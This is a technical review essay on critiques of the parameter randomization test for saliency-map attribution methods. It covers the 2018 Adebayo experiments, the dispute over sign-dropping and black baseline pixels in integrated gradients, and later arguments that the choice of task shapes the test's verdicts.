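# Critiques of parameter randomization as a test of explanation quality

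## How the parameter randomization test works and what it was taken to show

A feature attribution method takes a neural network and one input and gives each feature of the input a score, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the network's output. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores form an attribution map with the same shape as the image, often called a saliency map or heatmap. People use these maps to find out what a network relied on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map with its high scores concentrated on the snow would expose this fault.

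The parameter randomization test checks an explanation method by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, recomputing the method's saliency map for the same input, and comparing the two maps. A method passes if its map changes substantially and fails if the map stays much the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because nobody knows what a network actually relied on, so there is no correct map to compare against. Wang and colleagues point out that a map of d scores has d unknowns while the prediction supplies a single number, so infinitely many maps fit. Researchers had often judged maps by visual appeal instead, but Adebayo and colleagues argued that a map can look right for reasons that have little to do with the network. Users need a map to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes.

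### The attribution methods

Write S(x) for the logit of the class under explanation, the raw score a classifier gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. The simplest map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel changed a little. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x̄, usually all zeros, to x, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two:

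(x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The averaging deals with a problem called saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The function rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but it has almost flattened out by x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated gradients returns the full 0.993.

Guided backpropagation changes how gradients are computed at the ReLUs, the units that pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient flows back through every ReLU that was active on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also discards negative backward signals, so a unit passes down the signal R from above only if both R and the unit's activation f are positive, and otherwise passes down zero. Wang and colleagues note the drawback that the map cannot show evidence against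 a class.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel k has a two-dimensional grid of activations A_k. It averages ∂S/∂A_k over all positions to get a weight α_k, then returns ReLU(Σ α_k A_k), a coarse map of regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to add pixel-level detail.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for passing a network's output score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's contribution, until the whole score is distributed over the input pixels. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the LRP-ε rule produces the same map as gradient × input, up to a scaling factor, while other LRP rules produce different maps.

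### Randomize, recompute, compare

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the test with a model of two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the gradient map. With w = (4, −1) and x = (1, 2), the gradient map is (4, −1), while gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give (4, −2). If the weights are replaced with random ones, say (−0.5, 2), the gradient map becomes (−0.5, 2) and the other two become (−0.5, 4). A procedure that returned the contrast |x₁ − x₂| would fail the test because it would give 1 both times.

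The experimenter has to decide which of a deep network's layers to randomize. The 2018 experiments used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). For each trained network, the researchers computed the maps for a set of inputs, then randomized the layers in two ways.

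In top-down randomization, which they call cascading, they re-initialized the output layer and recomputed the map, then re-initialized the next layer down as well, and continued towards the input until no learned weight remained. Inception v3 went through this in 17 blocks, losing its filter weights, biases and normalization variables along the way. In single-layer randomization they re-initialized one layer and left all the others as trained, in order to see how far a map depends on that layer alone. The random values came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. (In a companion test they trained the same architecture on randomly permuted labels and compared its maps with those of the normally trained network.)

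Comparing the maps requires a measure of similarity, and the researchers used several.

- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the orderings of the two maps' scores. They computed it once on the signed scores and once on absolute values. The choice can matter a great deal: the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both maps and compares the means, variances and covariance inside it.
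- The histogram-of-gradients measure (HOG) divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, tallies the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and takes the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two tallies. The "gradients" here are changes of brightness across the picture and have nothing to do with derivatives of the network.

They applied SSIM and HOG only to the ImageNet maps, since both measures suit natural images. To learn what a low value looks like, they also compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure Gaussian noise. All four averages fell within 0.002 of zero. The highest figure in any of their comparisons with noise, including those between two noise maps, was 0.078, for HOG. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore far above what unrelated maps produce, though the paper set no threshold between passing and failing.

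### The verdicts of 2018

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed the same on every architecture and data set, however much of the network was random. Randomizing a single layer at a time gave the same results. For an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from skeletal X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map produced with a completely random network.

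Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In one series, the outline of a bird remained recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and rank correlation on absolute values, SSIM and HOG all reflected that resemblance. Rank correlation on signed scores, however, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Randomization had scrambled the signs but left much of the pattern of magnitudes intact. Other researchers took up the question of whether signs or magnitudes should count that same year.

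Adebayo and colleagues attributed the surviving pattern to the multiplication by the input. In the two-weight model, if x₂ is 0, gradient × input gives that feature a score of 0 whatever the weights are. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so most of its map is 0 for any network. To isolate the effect, they multiplied a fixed image by vectors of random numbers instead of a gradient, and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially for sparse inputs.

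Grad-CAM passed the test, and guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it, but on Inception v3 the SSIM curves for all three lay together at the top of the plot. A reader with only the SSIM figures could not have told which method passed. The verdicts drew on several measures and on how the maps looked, so someone applying the test with a single measure may well reach different verdicts.

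### Edge detectors and the argument from invariance

The paper interprets the failures by comparing the maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp transitions in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data or model, yet its output closely resembles some attribution maps. In a photograph with one clear object, such as a bird, it outlines the same object the classifier names. A viewer who expects the map to show the bird will see its outline and mistake the edges for an explanation. Guided backpropagation and its variants, which hardly reacted to randomization, also produced the maps that most resembled an edge detector's output.

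A small calculation shows where the edges come from. Take a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter w to an image, passes the result through ReLUs, and adds everything up. Its gradient at a pixel is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and each a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In a uniform patch of the image all the neighbouring ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient has the same value throughout. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edges therefore appear even when w is random. But the formula also contains the weights themselves, so the values on either side of an edge move when the weights do. Resemblance to an edge detector thus cannot show by itself that a method ignores the weights. The randomization result has to carry that claim.

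Adebayo and colleagues base their general argument on what they call invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. Every method has some, but they reason that a method can safely be rejected for a task if it has an invariance incompatible with that task. Their main example is debugging. A fault that a network picked up in training lies in its weights, so a map that would look the same under any weights cannot help anyone find it.

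They qualified this because an untrained network's architecture already shapes what it responds to, and randomly initialized networks can be used for tasks such as removing noise from a picture. A reader might still learn something about that built-in bias from a map that depends on the architecture but not the weights. They would confine such a method to tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

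### Rejecting, ranking and certifying

Researchers have since used the test to reject methods that ignore the weights, to rank methods by how much their maps change, and to certify methods as faithful. Each use rests on a different premise. Changing under randomization is *necessary* for faithfulness if every faithful method does it, in which case failing the test would show that a method is unfaithful. It is *sufficient* if every method that does it is faithful, in which case passing would show that a method is faithful.

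Rejecting a method because it fails the test requires only that passing be necessary for faithfulness, and the 2018 paper argues for using the test this way. This use assumes that the network computes something substantially different for the input once its weights are randomized. If it does, a faithful map must change too. If part of the original computation survives, a faithful map may keep part of its shape, and a high similarity score no longer counts against the method. Much of the later criticism depends on how much of the computation survives, which is an empirical question for each network and each way of randomizing it.

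Using the test to rank methods assumes that, among methods whose maps do change, a larger change means greater faithfulness. The argument from invariance does not support that assumption, but the test is still commonly used to compare methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a game-theoretic way of computing attributions, reports how much similarity remains for a range of methods after the whole network is randomized, averaged over 565 images. Two of these methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, estimate scores by altering regions of the image and recording the output. The output of a fully random ResNet-50 no longer depends on those regions, so both methods return a constant map. The paper sets their similarity to 0 by convention, which gives them an excellent score on this test.

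*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the published shortcomings of top-down randomization but keeps the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool" for comparing how sensitive methods are to the weights. In its test on VGG16, an older image classifier, randomizing the last three layers left the maps of SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. Their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

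The choice of measure can reverse how two methods rank. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports how similar six methods' maps remained after full randomization of an image model with built-in explanations. By cosine similarity, integrated gradients changed the most, at 0.628, while the model's built-in explanations barely changed, at 0.963. The overlap between the highest-scoring tenth of each map gives the opposite order, with 0.225 for integrated gradients and 0.109 for the built-in explanations, where chance would give about 0.10. The paper plausibly attributes the high cosine values to the smoothness of the maps. But it also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures, which its overlap figures contradict.

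Passing the test is not sufficient to show that an explanation is correct, as the two-weight model illustrates. Suppose a method returned (w₂, w₁), the right numbers in the wrong order. Its map depends only on the weights and changes completely when they do, so it passes the test despite being wrong about both features. Sarpong and Commey state that an attribution method must pass the randomization checks to count as an explanation, but that it can pass them and still be uninformative. Adebayo and colleagues did not claim that passing was sufficient. They offered their work as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", although they also described the tests as a way of assessing the "scope and quality" of explanations, which is easy to read as a broader claim.

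### Where recent reviews place the test

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. It places the parameter randomization test under fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Fidelity also covers occlusion tests, which cover or blur the regions a map ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. The paper states the randomization test's purpose as verifying that explanations are "truly reflective of the black-box model's learned reasoning", which comes close to saying that passing certifies an explanation. Its rationale, that an explanation which stays the same under randomization is probably generic, only supports rejecting explanations that fail.

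Dembinsky and colleagues also sort measures by how far they interfere with the model, and they put the test among those that alter the model itself. They write that such measures help to benchmark a method in general, but that only measures that leave the model alone inform a user about the quality of an explanation in the setting where it is used. So even on the classification most favourable to the test, a method's passing it is little evidence about the quality of the map a clinician or a loan officer has on the screen.

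Other reviewers keep randomization apart from faithfulness. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, earlier reviews by Hedström and colleagues and by Bommer and colleagues give it its own category. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) does the same and describes it as a frequent sanity check, but leaves it out of its benchmark of 32 data sets on the grounds that such tests are more useful for deep networks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy about a model's behaviour on a particular input, and its formal account covers only evaluations that hold the model fixed and vary the input. The paper gives retraining the model as an example of what this excludes, and randomizing the weights also changes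 the model.

Sarpong and Commey say the test measures "non-degeneracy" with respect to the model, which is probably the most exact label in these reviews, and their checklist for attribution studies includes reporting the result. Their summary of the evidence is less exact. They list gradient × input and integrated gradients as simply passing, although the 2018 experiments found that the maps lost their signs but kept much of their structure. They also write that Adebayo and colleagues found that the deconvolutional network failed, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test that older method.

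## The 2018 exchange over integrated gradients

The mixed verdict on integrated gradients came out of a dispute that began before the conference paper appeared. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. Their only numerical measure was rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per data set. For integrated gradients and the plain gradient, the correlation fell at first and then held steady while they randomized the middle blocks of Inception v3. Even the plain gradient, which later passed the test, looked suspect at that stage.

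They conjectured that the maps depend mainly on a network's lower layers. If the network computes f(g(x)), where g stands for the lower layers and f for the upper ones, a map would reflect g(x) and very little of f. Random lower layers still pick up simple structure in an image, so the map would change little when the layers were randomized. In support they cited Alain and Bengio, who had classified MNIST digits with a 2% error rate using features from a random convolutional network.

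In June 2018, *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) proposed a simpler explanation for the high correlations. Sundararajan and Taly had developed integrated gradients with Yan in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), designing it to satisfy two axioms that they thought every attribution method should meet. Their note considered only integrated gradients on MNIST and traced the correlations to two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values of the scores before comparing them, and they had included pixels whose score is zero for every possible network.

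### Dropping the signs

A network that only adds up weighted pixels, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, shows how absolute values can hide changes in sign. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. Suppose an image has four pixels, the trained weights are all 5, and randomization replaces them with −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

| Pixel brightness | Score, trained network | Score, randomized network |
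|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 |

The pixels have the same order in both maps when ranked by absolute value, so the rank correlation is 1 and the method fails the test outright. When the signs are kept, the pixel that counted most in favour of the class in the first map counts most against it in the second, and the correlation is −0.2.

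Sundararajan and Taly found the same contrast on 50 randomly chosen MNIST digits. Rank correlation on absolute values stayed high as they randomized the network from the top down, while rank correlation on signed scores fell to 0.0.

Signed correlation also needs careful interpretation, because a strongly negative value still indicates that two maps are related. If randomization had flipped all four signs in the example, the new map would have been the exact negative of the original, and the correlation would have been −1. *Playing the network backward* reports two maps that became anti-correlated under full randomization, one from Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet-50 and one from a method called TIBAV on a vision transformer. It sensibly marks the value closest to zero, rather than the lowest, as the best result.

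### Pixels that match the baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero whatever the weights are. The baseline was black, as are nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image. When absolute values are taken, zero is the lowest possible score, so these pixels tie for last in both maps.

This can dominate the rank correlation. For example, four lit pixels might score 4, 3, 2 and 1 in one map and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the other. Their order is reversed, so their rank correlation is −1. Adding sixteen black pixels, which score zero in both maps, raises the correlation over all twenty to +0.97.

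More generally, if a fraction p of the pixels score zero in both maps and the rest have unrelated positive scores, the rank correlation of a large map comes to about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.5 this gives 0.86, which fits the reply's simulation, where random vectors with half their entries at zero had a correlation above 0.8. For p = 0.8 it gives 0.98, so no theory about lower layers is needed to explain the workshop paper's correlations of nearly 1.0 on MNIST.

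Sundararajan and Taly then recomputed the correlation on absolute values, using only the pixels that were not black. It dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input. The map of a random network is in effect the image times random numbers, so a bright pixel tends to get a large score. When they multiplied digits by random vectors and compared the products, the average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437.

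That figure is a better baseline than zero for a method of this kind. In the conference paper, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations with noise that they had not multiplied by the image. For integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, the correlation on absolute values was 0.0006. Compared with that, 0.42 on MNIST looks like a considerable resemblance, but random numbers in place of the gradient would produce a correlation as high.

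The objection about signs carries more weight than the one about black pixels. Excluding the black pixels without keeping the signs left a correlation of 0.4, while keeping the signs without excluding any black pixels brought it to zero. This is because a random network's scores are about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the black pixels rank in the middle of its map and add nothing to the correlation.

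Researchers still run into the problem of shared zeros. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of graph-based models of the Earth system, uses Pearson's correlation for its randomization tests because the many near-zero entries in its maps would inflate Spearman's. Pearson's correlation is less vulnerable, but shared zeros can still inflate it when the scores are absolute values. If 80% of the entries are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, Pearson's correlation is still 0.71.

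Leaving out the black pixels corrects the statistic, but integrated gradients itself gives those pixels scores of zero when the baseline is black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows on ImageNet photographs that the method produces different maps with different baselines. With a white baseline, black pixels could receive scores and pure white ones could not. An anonymous reviewer of the conference paper by Adebayo and colleagues thought that black made some sense as a reference for MNIST, where it marks the absence of a stroke, but saw no reason to treat black in a photograph differently from grey or white. The reviewer considered this the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input, and regarded the structure that survived randomization as a side effect.

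### What the scores add up to

The reply also relied on a property called completeness: the scores of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline,

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄)

This follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x̄ + α(x − x̄) moves from the baseline to the input, and the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating the left side of that equation gives the total change in output, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. In the four-pixel example the output at the black baseline is 0, so the sums of 10 and 0 are the outputs of the trained and the randomized network. (The property also exposes a slip in the conference paper, whose formula for a linear model gives every pixel half its proper score. The slip does not affect any ranking.)

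Sundararajan and Taly used these sums to connect the maps to the network's output. In a figure with several MNIST digits, they computed scores for each digit's original label, drew the positive and negative scores separately, and printed the sum of the raw scores under each map. As they randomized more layers, the logit for that label dropped and the sum approached 0. Parts of a digit 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's maps appeared to highlight entire strokes, while those of the randomized networks looked disjointed.

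Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that the falling sums were not visible in their maps, because they had rescaled each map so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 255. In the four-pixel example, the trained network's largest score is ten times the randomized network's, but both become 255 after rescaling.

However, completeness is weaker evidence than the signed correlations, because it fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. A method that gave every pixel an equal share of F(x) − F(x̄) would satisfy completeness for every network, and its sums would follow the randomized logit just as exactly, but it would not show which pixels mattered. The sum probably also approached zero partly because the random weights were small, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Larger weights could have given the randomized network a large logit and the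 map a large sum.

### The answer in the conference paper

Adebayo and colleagues later added a note to the workshop paper, saying that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* superseded it and addressed the concerns in the reply. Besides the signed correlations, the conference paper includes a version of the maps with different colours for positive and negative scores.

The authors largely conceded the numerical point about signs. On Inception v3, the signed curves for integrated gradients, gradient × input and the plain gradient coincide as they fall to zero, so by this measure integrated gradients changes as much as a method that passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) concludes from the reply that integrated gradients passes when the signs are kept, and that preprocessing may have skewed some of the 2018 results. This is a fair criticism of the workshop paper,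 but it overlooks that the conference paper had also published the signed result.

Adebayo and colleagues did not concede that the signed result settled the matter, because people inspect maps by eye and the outline of the bird was still there. In a footnote they granted that rescaling a map hides completeness, but they contended that such properties do not affect how people perceive the picture.

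They had some numerical support for this. The SSIM and HOG scores that showed the resemblance were computed on maps with the signs intact, so taking absolute values cannot fully explain it. The HOG result is weaker evidence than the SSIM result because the scikit-image function they used puts opposite directions of brightness change in the same bin, so swapping light and dark barely changes its output.

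The two groups had also run almost the same experiment, multiplying an image by random vectors, but drew different lessons from it. Sundararajan and Taly treated the result as the lowest correlation one should expect. Adebayo and colleagues took it as a warning that methods which approximate gradient × input might mostly return the input wherever the gradient looks like noise. These readings are compatible. If bright pixels get large scores from almost any network, a viewer who looks only at magnitudes learns a good deal about the image but little about the network. The map could still be faithful, since a bright pixel may really contribute more to the output even in a random network.

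### A fault in the method or a fault in the picture

A year after the reply, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that an explanation can mislead either because the attribution method distorts what the model does or because the picture distorts the method's scores. They called it dangerous to show the size of a score without its sign, because maps from two very different networks can then look alike.

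Their measurements show that a picture can leave out most of the attribution even without dropping the signs of the scores. For a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat", they displayed the positive scores of integrated gradients with brightness proportional to the score. Only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, a display would need to show about 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the attribution.

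Some ways of displaying attribution scores include the original image. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) uses the scores as a soft mask over the photograph, so the viewer sees parts of the photograph. Two networks with quite different scores could therefore produce similar pictures because of the display, not the attribution method.

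Comparing the raw scores, with their signs, before comparing the pictures helps tell these faults apart. When the model's parameters are randomized, the scores from guided backpropagation barely change, so displaying them differently can't fix the problem, whereas the scores from integrated gradients do change, and much of the resemblance between the maps comes from taking absolute values or rescaling.

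Restoring the signs may not fully fix the visualization, though. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that pixels with negative scores often lie beside pixels with positive ones, probably on either side of an edge that the network detects. They considered these negative scores redundant, and recommended showing experts both kinds at first, then suppressing the negative ones if they mostly add clutter. If randomization only swaps the signs on the two sides of an edge, signed correlation can drop sharply while the outline stays in place. To see the change, a viewer would have to notice that two thin lines of colour had switched places. On this point, the defenders' later work supports the original authors.

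Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper had failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, and for integrated gradients on MNIST they were right. Adebayo and colleagues' remaining claim, that a person would miss the difference between a trained network's map and a random one's, is plausible, but they based it on their own inspection and on similarity measures. Neither side asked viewers to tell the maps apart. The 2019 paper included a study with five ophthalmologists, who compared different displays of the same scores for retinal photographs. They preferred the unadjusted display, by about two to one, to a display that made more of the scores visible, mostly because the fuller display highlighted irrelevant features. Since every map came from the same trained network, the study could not test whether they would have noticed a map from a random network.

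## Digits and single-object photographs: how the choice of task decides the verdict

A trained network's map and a random network's map may look alike because both networks respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that this could easily happen on the data sets behind the 2018 verdicts. An MNIST image shows one digit on a black background, so a correct map for a trained classifier can hardly highlight anything but the digit. If a random network also forms a reasonable representation of the image, a map that highlights the digit could be correct for that network too. The two maps would then match no matter how faithful the method was. Yona and Greenfeld suspected a similar effect on ImageNet, where they describe the typical photograph as showing a single centred object that matches the label.

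Suppose a network's output is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b measure how much there is to see in the left and right halves of an image. If only the left half contains an object, a = 1 and b = 0. The output then comes entirely from the left half, both for a trained network with weights (4, 0) and for a random network with weights (0.5, −0.6), because an empty half contributes nothing under any weights. If both halves contain an object, a = b = 1. The trained network's output still comes only from the left half, but in the random network the left half contributes 0.5 and the right half −0.6. A perfectly accurate explanation method would therefore highlight the same half for both networks on the first image, but not on the second.

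To reject a method, a tester must assume that a network with random weights computes something substantially different from the trained network for the same input. The argument is against this premise.

### What a random network responds to

Random networks respond to objects because of their architecture. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image. Over a black background, every product of weight and pixel is zero, so without a bias term the filter and the ReLU after it both output zero. The next layer then receives zeros everywhere except on the digit and in a margin around it as wide as the filter's reach, and it processes them in the same way. The early layers of such a network are therefore active only on and around the digit, whatever the weights are. In photographs, which have no black background, even a random filter picks out edges, as the calculation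 in the 2018 paper showed.

Random layers also keep similar images similar. If the angle between two inputs is θ, a wide layer of ReLUs with random Gaussian weights turns them into outputs whose cosine similarity is about

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

This is 1 for inputs that point in the same direction, 0.61 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0.32 for inputs at right angles. It falls steadily as θ grows, so two sevens that resembled each other before the layer still resemble each other more than a seven and a zero do. This is why a simple classifier can recognize digits from a random network's features, a result the 2018 workshop paper cited. Adebayo and colleagues cited more work of this kind in the conference paper, including Saxe and colleagues' study of random weights as feature extractors.

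However, even if a random network's hidden layers preserve the digit, its output need not depend on the digit as a trained logit does. The output is an arbitrary mixture of the network's features. The digit dominates that mixture only because the image contains nothing else, and chance determines which strokes raise the output and which lower it. The argument can therefore explain why two maps agree about where the important pixels are, but not why they would agree about signs. The 2018 results for integrated gradients on MNIST fit this pattern, since the outline survived and the signed correlation fell to zero.

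Top-down randomization also leaves the lower layers trained for much of the test, which preserves more of the original computation, but Yona and Greenfeld's argument applies even when every layer is random.

### The task as a common cause

Yona and Greenfeld restate the test's purpose in causal terms, as measuring how much the map for a given image changes if someone replaces the trained network with a random one. They analyze this effect with a graph of four variables. The task T is a joint distribution of images and labels, such as MNIST with its ten digit labels. X is the image being explained, M is the choice between a trained and a random network, and S is the map. Arrows run from X and M to S because the map depends on both, and from T to X and M because the task supplies the test images and the training data.

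The graph contains a second path between the model and the map, which runs backwards from M to T and then forwards through X to S. Causal theorists call this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into M. An association along such a path can be mistaken for an effect of M on S. Choosing MNIST determines what the trained network learns and also guarantees that every test image contains only a digit. The standard remedy is to compare the trained and random networks separately within each task, then average the differences over the tasks.

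In symbols, the effect for an image x is

Λ(x) = E[S | X = x, do(M = 1)] − E[S | X = x, do(M = 0)]

where do(M = 1) means that someone sets the model to the trained network and do(M = 0) that someone sets it to the random one. With the correction for the task, and for a method that always returns the same map for the same model and image, this becomes

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

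Here M_t is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like x came from task t. A method is sensitive to the model if Λ(x) is not zero. The 2018 test is the special case where the sum includes only "natural" tasks such as MNIST and ImageNet. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason for that restriction when the aim is to rule out a method altogether.

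The causal language is somewhat stronger than the argument supports. The randomization test already compares two maps of the same image, and by the rules of causal graphs, holding X fixed is enough to block the path that runs through X. The task still matters because networks trained on different tasks differ, so the effect of replacing them with random networks also differs. This limits how far a result generalizes, but it does not bias the result. The 2018 experiments measured how much the maps change on MNIST and ImageNet. Those measurements remain valid, but using them to judge the method in general requires further justification.

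### Tasks that require a network to ignore something

Yona and Greenfeld checked whether the verdicts carry over by building tasks on which a trained network should behave quite differently from a random one. They tested only the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which are closely related but had received opposite verdicts in 2018. They compared each trained network with a fully random one of the same architecture instead of randomizing layer by layer.

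For the first task, they deleted the lower half of MNIST digits with probability 1/2 and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete, which it did with perfect accuracy. (A caption in the paper has the top half missing instead.) They then computed guided backpropagation maps for complete digits. Adebayo and colleagues had found that these maps hardly differ between a digit classifier and a random network, but the maps clearly differed between the network trained to detect missing halves and a random network.

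This experiment also shows how the corrected criterion works. Suppose the standard task and the new one are equally likely beforehand. Every image in the standard task is complete, but only half of those in the new task are, so a complete digit comes from the standard task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. In the sum, the difference for the standard task is close to zero and the difference for the new task is large, so Λ(x) is about a third of the new task's difference, and guided backpropagation passes.

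In the second experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a second object (a rectangle or an empty circle) or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. On the same image, both attribution methods highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps for both trained networks looked different from those for the random network.

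For the third, they paired photographs from TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five classes (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream and gondola) and the other from a second group of five, which included baboons and payphones. Their positions were random, and the label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so a network had to learn to ignore the other photograph. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to an accuracy of about 0.77, where guessing among the five labels would give 0.2. In a pair with an espresso, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network but highlighted both photographs for a random ResNet-18.

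They did the same for the pretrained ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, which is perhaps the best evidence for the paper's main argument. That network had learned a great deal about photographs, but it had not been trained to favor one half of the pair over the other. Someone who compared only which regions were highlighted in its map and the random network's would have found little difference, and would have been wrong to blame the attribution method.

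### How much this rescues guided backpropagation

The evidence is mostly visual. Yona and Greenfeld show a limited number of example images and report no similarity scores, although one lesson of the 2018 paper was that a map's appearance is a poor guide. Their design partly makes up for this because they built the tasks and so knew which object a successful network must have used. They could therefore check whether the maps were right as well as whether they changed. The experiment with digits and shapes is especially persuasive because it compares two trained networks on the same image, so nobody has to guess what a random network should highlight.

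The experiments refute the strongest form of the 2018 claim, the statement in Adebayo and colleagues' abstract that some methods "are independent both of the model and of the data generating process". A method that highlights the digit for one network and the rectangle for another, in the same image, is not independent of the model. One clear case disproves total insensitivity, so the small number of examples matters less here than it would for estimating how often the maps change.

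But even if guided backpropagation maps change on one task when the weights are randomized, they may not be informative on tasks where they stay the same. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a digit classifier is running on its trained weights or on random ones. If the guided backpropagation map looks the same either way, the engineer can't tell from it which weights are loaded, however well the method separates espressos from baboons. Yona and Greenfeld could reply that even a perfect map would look the same for both networks on such a task. In that case the method would not be at fault, but its map still wouldn't help the engineer.

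The reply also has difficulty explaining the plain gradient's results. The 2018 tests applied the plain gradient and guided backpropagation to the same networks and images, but only the gradient maps changed. A gradient is exact for the network it comes from, so the trained and random networks must have responded differently to small changes in the pixels. Both methods were tested on the same task, so the choice of task cannot by itself explain why only one of them reflected the difference. Theoretical work points to the method instead. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation is invariant to changes in a network's parameters, particularly random Gaussian initialization, and seems to recover part of the input image.

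A defender of guided backpropagation could answer that the two methods agree about the region and differ only in detail. Gradient maps are grainy, and the grain changes with the weights even when the highlighted object does not. Averaging both methods' maps over larger regions before comparing them would help settle this, but Yona and Greenfeld did not do this. Their experiments show that the 2018 data sets made guided backpropagation look worse than it is, but not that the data sets were the only reason it failed.

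Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, goes further and takes a method's failure under weight randomization to show only that the network's built-in biases are strong enough to produce plausible maps for some combinations of method and task. This is a sound warning against generalizing from a single failure, but it doesn't account for the gradient, which passed on the same tasks despite the same built-in biases.

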